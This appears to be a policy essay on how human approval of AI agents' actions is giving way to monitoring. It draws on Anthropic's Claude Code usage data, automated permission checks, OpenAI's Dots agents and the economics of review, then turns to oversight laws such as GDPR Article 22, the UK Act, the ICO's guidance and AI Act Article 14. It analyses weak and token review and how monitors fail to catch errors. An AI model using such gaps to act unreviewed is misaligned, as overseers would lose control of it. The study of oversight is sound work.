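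Sytsma also calculated that the safety of tools would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times one year's economic output to make up for the lost growth, depending on how much the decision-maker dislikes risk. That is small compared with the harm of a global catastrophe. If tools would in fact prevent one, a government that could choose for everybody might well accept the lost growth.

A company, by contrast, keeps much of the profit from being faster, but a catastrophe would mostly harm other people, and its own restraint does little to prevent one while its rivals carry on. The RAND model estimates what people would give up by choosing tools. It doesn't include rival companies or countries, so it doesn't estimate how hard competition would push people towards agents.

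### From approving commands to watching

Coding agents provide the best record of people no longer approving an AI's actions, because the agents' developers can see how people use them. According to Anthropic, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some people may have taken a while to change a setting they never wanted. People who disliked working with an agent may also have left before their 750th session, which would raise the figure among those who stayed.

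People were also leaving the agent alone for longer. Its longest stretches of work, the top 0.1 per cent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, although the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was steady and did not jump when Anthropic released a new model, which suggests that users were granting freedom the models could already have handled. Among customers who build their own products on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87 per cent of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. Approving each step is less practical when a task has many steps, so people may check a smaller share of the actions on longer tasks.

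By the middle of 2026, many users had stopped requiring approval altogether. Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. About 62 per cent of users had ever switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. About half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and this share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python to run, and such programs can do almost anything.

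Anthropic then changed the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, starting on 14 August. Instead of asking the user first, the agent now acts unless another AI blocks the action. The change followed an experiment in which this automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. In October the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps, although the results it had published were specific to Claude Code.

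Constant prompts were a poor alternative for Anthropic because of how customers responded to them. Gusto, the software company, adopted the automated check because the prompts were driving its engineers to switch off all the checks. The new default probably made those engineers' work safer, since they had been working with no review at all, but it removed an approval step for people who had been reading their prompts.

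The gain in output was moderate. Among business customers, people who used the automated check produced about 25 per cent more pull requests, according to Anthropic. If the check caused the whole difference, Amdahl's law implies that approval prompts had been taking up about a fifth of the time, since removing a fifth of the time raises output by a quarter. But the keenest programmers may have adopted the check first, in which case its true effect is smaller. A pull request is also still a proposal until someone merges it. Competition has moved human approval to the end of the job at Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro, where engineers let agents work without prompts but still review the finished result.

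### Whether interrupting replaces approving

Experienced users of Claude Code also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic suggests that new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. Someone who can recognise problems may supervise better this way than by clicking through a hundred approval prompts. Anthropic therefore advises governments not to require human approval of every action, and to ask instead whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from such a policy, but the poor results of repeated approval also support it.

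The rise from 5 to 9 per cent is weak evidence of better supervision, though. A user who refuses a command at a prompt doesn't need to interrupt, so interruptions would rise when prompts disappear even if people were no more watchful. One turn can also contain a single action or hundreds, so if experienced users give the agent longer jobs, they might interrupt more often per turn but less often per action. People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with mistakes. In 17 per cent of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

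Interrupting also works only if there is time for it. An engineer can stop a misguided rewrite of a program after ten minutes and lose little. A command that shuts down the payroll server takes a second, and she would see it in the log only after it had run. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of actions by its customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Requiring approval for those actions would take little time, and people could supervise the rest by watching.

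Agents also return to proposing when they are unsure. When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason, in 35 per cent of cases, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The user still chooses between options, but the AI now decides which choices to bring to the user, so the user isn't asked about actions the AI has no doubts about.

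### Shopping, bills and cars

Consumer products are moving the same way, though with more limits on what the AI may do. OpenAI trained the ChatGPT agent it launched in July 2025 to ask before buying anything and to refuse risky jobs such as banking, Sherwood News reported. Its newer assistants, called Dots, keep working between conversations. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that they will "find ways to help before you ask". For example, a Dot might notice an unexpected rise in the user's internet bill and look for a better deal. Dots can also sign in to websites with the user's stored passwords, according to Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up*.

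At first, cost limited how many people could use Dots, which required a subscription starting at $100 a month (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz that the feature needed a lot of computing power and that a limited launch would help the company learn how people used it. Less than three months later, on 2 December 2026, OpenAI extended Dots to its cheaper Plus plan and switched them on by default for large business customers. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presents this as a move against Meta's rival agent, Muse.

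Purchases still need the user's approval. If a Dot finds a lower price for a television the user has already bought, it can check the shop's price-match policy, but it starts the refund request only after the user agrees. OpenAI has kept this requirement across products while competing hard for customers. Competition may even favour the requirement for purchases, because approving a few a week takes hardly any time and a wrong one annoys people a great deal.

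Karnofsky's example of a safe tool was Google Maps, which shows a route and leaves the driving to a person. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also owns Waymo, whose cars carry paying passengers without a driver. Engineers built a separate system to drive the cars, whereas Armstrong's argument about tools might lead readers to expect the map itself to become a driver. People who prefer to drive themselves still use the map, but many passengers evidently wanted to arrive without driving, as Gwern said they did.

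Institutions and public opinion can slow the adoption of an AI agent even when it does well on average. Waymo needs permits from California's regulators to carry passengers there without a driver. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) notes that self-driving cars meet resistance despite being safer than human drivers.

### When something else is slower than the reviewer

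Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to transform society, but they expect the pace to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients.

Amdahl's law limits the gain from speeding up one step to that step's share of the total time, which supports Kapoor and colleagues as well as Gwern. Suppose experts spend a week reviewing an AI's design for a drug that then goes through eight years of trials. Removing their review would shorten the process by about 0.2 per cent and give a company little advantage over its rivals. In high-frequency trading, human review might account for half the delay or far more. The pressure to remove people should therefore be strongest where a decision takes effect at once and nothing else holds up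 the work. Kapoor and colleagues would like to make the slow steps faster, for instance by testing more drugs in computer simulations. If they succeed, review will take up a larger share of the total time, and the incentive to remove it will grow.

Research laboratories may face the same limit. An AI that suggests more hypotheses does little for a laboratory that already has more than it can test. The laboratory needs to run more experiments, which it could do by hiring people, buying equipment, or letting AI systems operate the equipment it has. A slow step can therefore both limit what AI achieves and create demand for agents.

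People may also stay involved for longer in work that is hard to check. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with a clear test of success and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. Software is unusually easy to test. It accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through Anthropic's service for developers, and no other field made up more than a few per cent. The rapid loss of approvals in coding may therefore be a poor guide to law or medicine, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

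Liability gives companies another reason to keep a reviewer. At $120 an hour, a six-minute review costs $12. If a wrong shutdown could bring $1 million in claims, the review pays for itself as long as it prevents at least one such mistake in about 83,000 tasks. This holds only if the company has to pay the claims. Liability might also lead companies to keep the approval step without careful review, if a court or an insurer accepts a recorded approval as proof of care. Some laws go further and require a person to decide, regardless of the delay. Gwern accepts that legal rules and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents in some places, but expects the competitive pressure to remain.

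### Observations that would separate these views

The views of Gwern and of Kapoor and colleagues could both explain most of what has happened so far, because in coding, review takes a noticeable share of the time and there are few other obstacles. Their expectations differ more for other fields.

| What to watch | Expected if competition dominates | Expected if institutions set the pace |
|---|---|---|
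| Approval of single steps in medicine, law and finance | It declines as models improve, as it did in coding | It stays common while models improve |
| Approval of purchases by consumer agents | One company drops it and rivals soon follow | It survives after a rival has dropped it |
| Companies that stop reviewing AI's work | They outgrow similar companies, even after paying for mistakes | They grow no faster, because other steps hold them up |

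Comparing products that companies sell under different legal rules would show the effect of liability. If a company keeps approval gates only where it must pay for its agent's mistakes, the law is probably the reason. If it keeps them everywhere, the reason may be that customers want them.

To test Barak's view, a developer could take one model trained only on prediction and give several copies different amounts of reinforcement learning. Each copy would then write plans for problems unlike those used in training, without being allowed to act, and experts would rate the plans without knowing which copy wrote them. If more reinforcement learning hardly improved the plans, the models' planning ability would come mostly from prediction, and companies could build good advisers without training agents first. If it improved the plans a great deal, the best advisers would come from the same training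 as the best agents.

The users in Anthropic's data chose how to supervise, so testing whether interrupting is better than approving requires random assignment. A company could randomly assign half of its experienced engineers to approve each step and the other half to watch the agent and interrupt. Testers would plant the same errors in both groups' sessions on a copy of the company's servers, then count how many errors each group stopped before they took effect. Some errors should unfold slowly and others, like the payroll shutdown, in a second.

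## Laws that require a person to decide

Some laws require a person to take part in a decision even when competition would push that person out. They apply mainly to decisions about people, such as loans and jobs, and to uses of AI that lawmakers consider high-risk. These laws can require only that a person be present, or that the person's review be effective. An engineer who clicks "approve" without reading satisfies a rule that only requires presence, even though the review achieves nothing.

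Most of these laws cover decisions about people, so they don't apply to shutting down the forty idle servers. But suppose the cloud-bill AI looks for another saving by scoring the company's freelance developers on how much server capacity they waste, and proposes ending the contracts of the ten with the worst scores. A manager reads the list and emails all ten to end their contracts. The company's legal duties then depend partly on whether the AI advised the manager or, in effect, made the decision.

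### The credit score that counted as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

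A company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a manager click a button. Europe's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be more than "a token review", as recounted in *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026).

It is harder to say whether an AI that only gives advice can itself make a decision. SCHUFA, a German company, sells credit scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that the lenders made the actual decisions, an argument one would expect from any supplier of a system that only makes proposals.

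The EU's Court of Justice rejected this defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Article 22 has three conditions, and the court found that the score met all of them:

- There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include calculating a score.
- The decision must be solely automated. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone.
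- It must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

Producing a score is therefore itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If the lender had made the only decision, the woman could not have demanded the reasoning behind her score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have decided nothing. The lender could not have given it to her either, because lenders generally don't have it.

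The court also called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody complains. A company that produces such scores must qualify for one of the exceptions and provide the safeguards that go with it.

An AI's legal status therefore depends on what people do with its proposals as well as on whether it has the passwords. If an outside firm's AI produced the list of freelancers, and managers nearly always followed it, the list could count as the decision. The firm might not know how closely its customers follow its lists. The court set no threshold for how much reliance is too much, and its only guidance is the phrase "almost all cases". A high rate of agreement also doesn't prove that people relied on the AI.

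Article 22 requires a person to have some influence on the result, not just to be present, but it doesn't require them to judge well. A manager who studied all ten files and misjudged half of them would still have been meaningfully involved.

Freelancers may catch some of those mistakes. In February 2025, according to Rijo, the court ruled that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that claims trade secrecy must take that claim to a regulator or court. A freelancer who learns that the AI counted a week of heavy server use against her can point out that her client ordered the test that caused it.

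In August 2026, Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* reported that the Dutch data protection authority had fined Uber for letting software suspend drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The authority's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed these decisions first. According to Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the software deactivated accounts from 2018 to 2022 with no human review, and Uber has appealed. If an employee had approved the suspensions without examining them closely, the regulator would have had to decide how much review is enough.

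### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can specify cases that do or don't count as meaningful human involvement, if Parliament approves.

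These rules took effect in February 2026 and are more permissive than the EU's. A company may generally use software alone to make significant decisions about people, as long as it informs them and lets them give their views, have a person intervene and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

The same Act contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer had that opportunity but never used it.

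The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, asks whether a person can exercise real influence before the decision takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that when the regulator examined recruitment software, most employers believed the software only supported their decisions, but the evidence indicated that they were using it to make solely automated ones.

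In one of the ICO's case studies, software marks each job candidate red, amber or green. The manager, though trained to review every application, reads the green ones, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though green candidates in the same process get proper consideration. If the software scores a good candidate too low, that candidate is probably marked red and hardly reviewed.

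The ICO would count a recruiter as a reviewer if they weigh every candidate's score and answers alongside other information, such as a CV. It doesn't count the people who designed the scoring, because they finished their work before there was a real decision to make. By the same reasoning, an overseer who rated an AI's answers during training wouldn't count as a reviewer.

The ICO's draft guidance, issued for consultation in March 2026, also expects reviewers to be trained to understand a system's logic, limitations and risks, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The UK test comes closer than Article 22 to requiring effective review, because it includes the reviewer's competence. But a competent reviewer with full authority can still miss most errors, and the test doesn't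 require anyone to count them.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates both the design and use of AI systems. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those used for hiring, for credit scoring, or as a safety component in certain products. An AI that scores freelancers for dismissal would probably be high-risk, while one that only proposes server shutdowns probably would not.

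The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The table lists, with invented examples, what the reviewer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| What the reviewer must be able to do | For the AI that scores freelancers |
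|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults | Know that it reads only three weeks of logs, and notice if every score falls overnight |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much | Remember that managers tend to accept the list as it stands |
| Interpret the output correctly | Tell whether a low score means waste or missing data |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system | Keep a freelancer whom the AI ranked last |
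| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halt the process before any emails go out |

The second row concerns *automation bias*, the law's term for what researchers call overreliance. The Act mentions it particularly for systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. Lawmakers therefore saw advice as a case where people may stop thinking for themselves, not as a safe alternative to letting the system act.

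The Act's requirement is fairly modest, though. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that providers must enable reviewers to be aware of automation bias. A warning in the training material might be enough, but knowing about a weakness doesn't remove it. The programmers who missed most of the silent faults in their code had been told that the automatic checks covered only basic functions.

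The word "effectively" suggests that the review has to work, but it isn't clear how to test whether it does. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that defining standards for effective oversight is an unsolved problem and that compliance tests will probably be complex. Until such standards exist, regulators will struggle to check whether reviewers press a stop button at the right time, even though they can fairly easily check whether the button exists.

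Article 14 is stricter about software that identifies people remotely, for instance from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The second check adds little if both people misread the same blurry image. EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone's detention.

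No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the Council and Parliament agreed to one in May 2026, according to the EU diplomatic service's *Artificial Intelligence*. The new dates are in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July 2026:

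| High-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that were in use before those dates | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A system already on the market on its compliance date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are later copies of the same model. A developer that first sells a hiring system in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to private employers for years without meeting Article 14. The regulation attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. Article 22 of the GDPR may also change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the Commission's proposed amendments were still under negotiation.

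### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies require. He also objected that, because the policies assume people can do it, a government agency can adopt a flawed algorithm and point to the reviewer as the safeguard. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the official who approved the decision rather than on the agency or the company that sold the algorithm.

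Before an agency uses the system, Green would require it to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to show by experiment that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then examine this evidence, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

Research since 2022 has mostly supported his first point, finding that reviewers miss many faults even when they have time to look. His second point follows if lawmakers permit a system only because somebody will review it. The ICO's findings on recruitment fit this pattern, because employers believed that their managers' involvement made the software only an aid.

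A defender of the rules can reply that the person is there to hear objections as well as to catch errors. Someone who has lost a job or a loan can state their case to a person who can change the result, and may supply a fact missing from the file. This is valuable even if reviewers seldom notice mistakes unprompted. But it helps only those who find out about the decision and have the time and confidence to object, so it is a poor reason to trust decisions that nobody contests.

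The ICO's position suggests another reply, which is to improve the review. The ICO holds that meaningful involvement can be a safeguard in itself, as long as every candidate gets it. This is possible but slow. If 200 people apply for a job and a recruiter spends ten minutes on each, the review takes more than 33 hours, and the employer loses much of the time the software was meant to save. An employer under pressure will be tempted to go back to glancing at the red candidates.

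Green's alternative also has drawbacks. While an agency gathers its evidence, officials go on deciding unaided, and they may be slower or less fair than the algorithm would have been. Reviewers may also do better in a trial than in routine work a year later. These are weak reasons to skip testing before a system is used, though they are good reasons to continue it afterward. A lender or benefits office makes thousands of similar decisions, enough to measure how often its reviewers catch errors planted as a test. Article 22, Article 14 and the UK Act do not require this measurement.

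### Military decisions

Governments have said less about what a person must do in military decisions. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America (November 2026), no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

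Even if Bessent's account is accurate, the rule he described requires only that a person be involved in the decision. An officer who has ten seconds to veto a strike meets that requirement, as does one who spends an hour checking the target. Without an agreed text, neither government can hold the other to the longer check.
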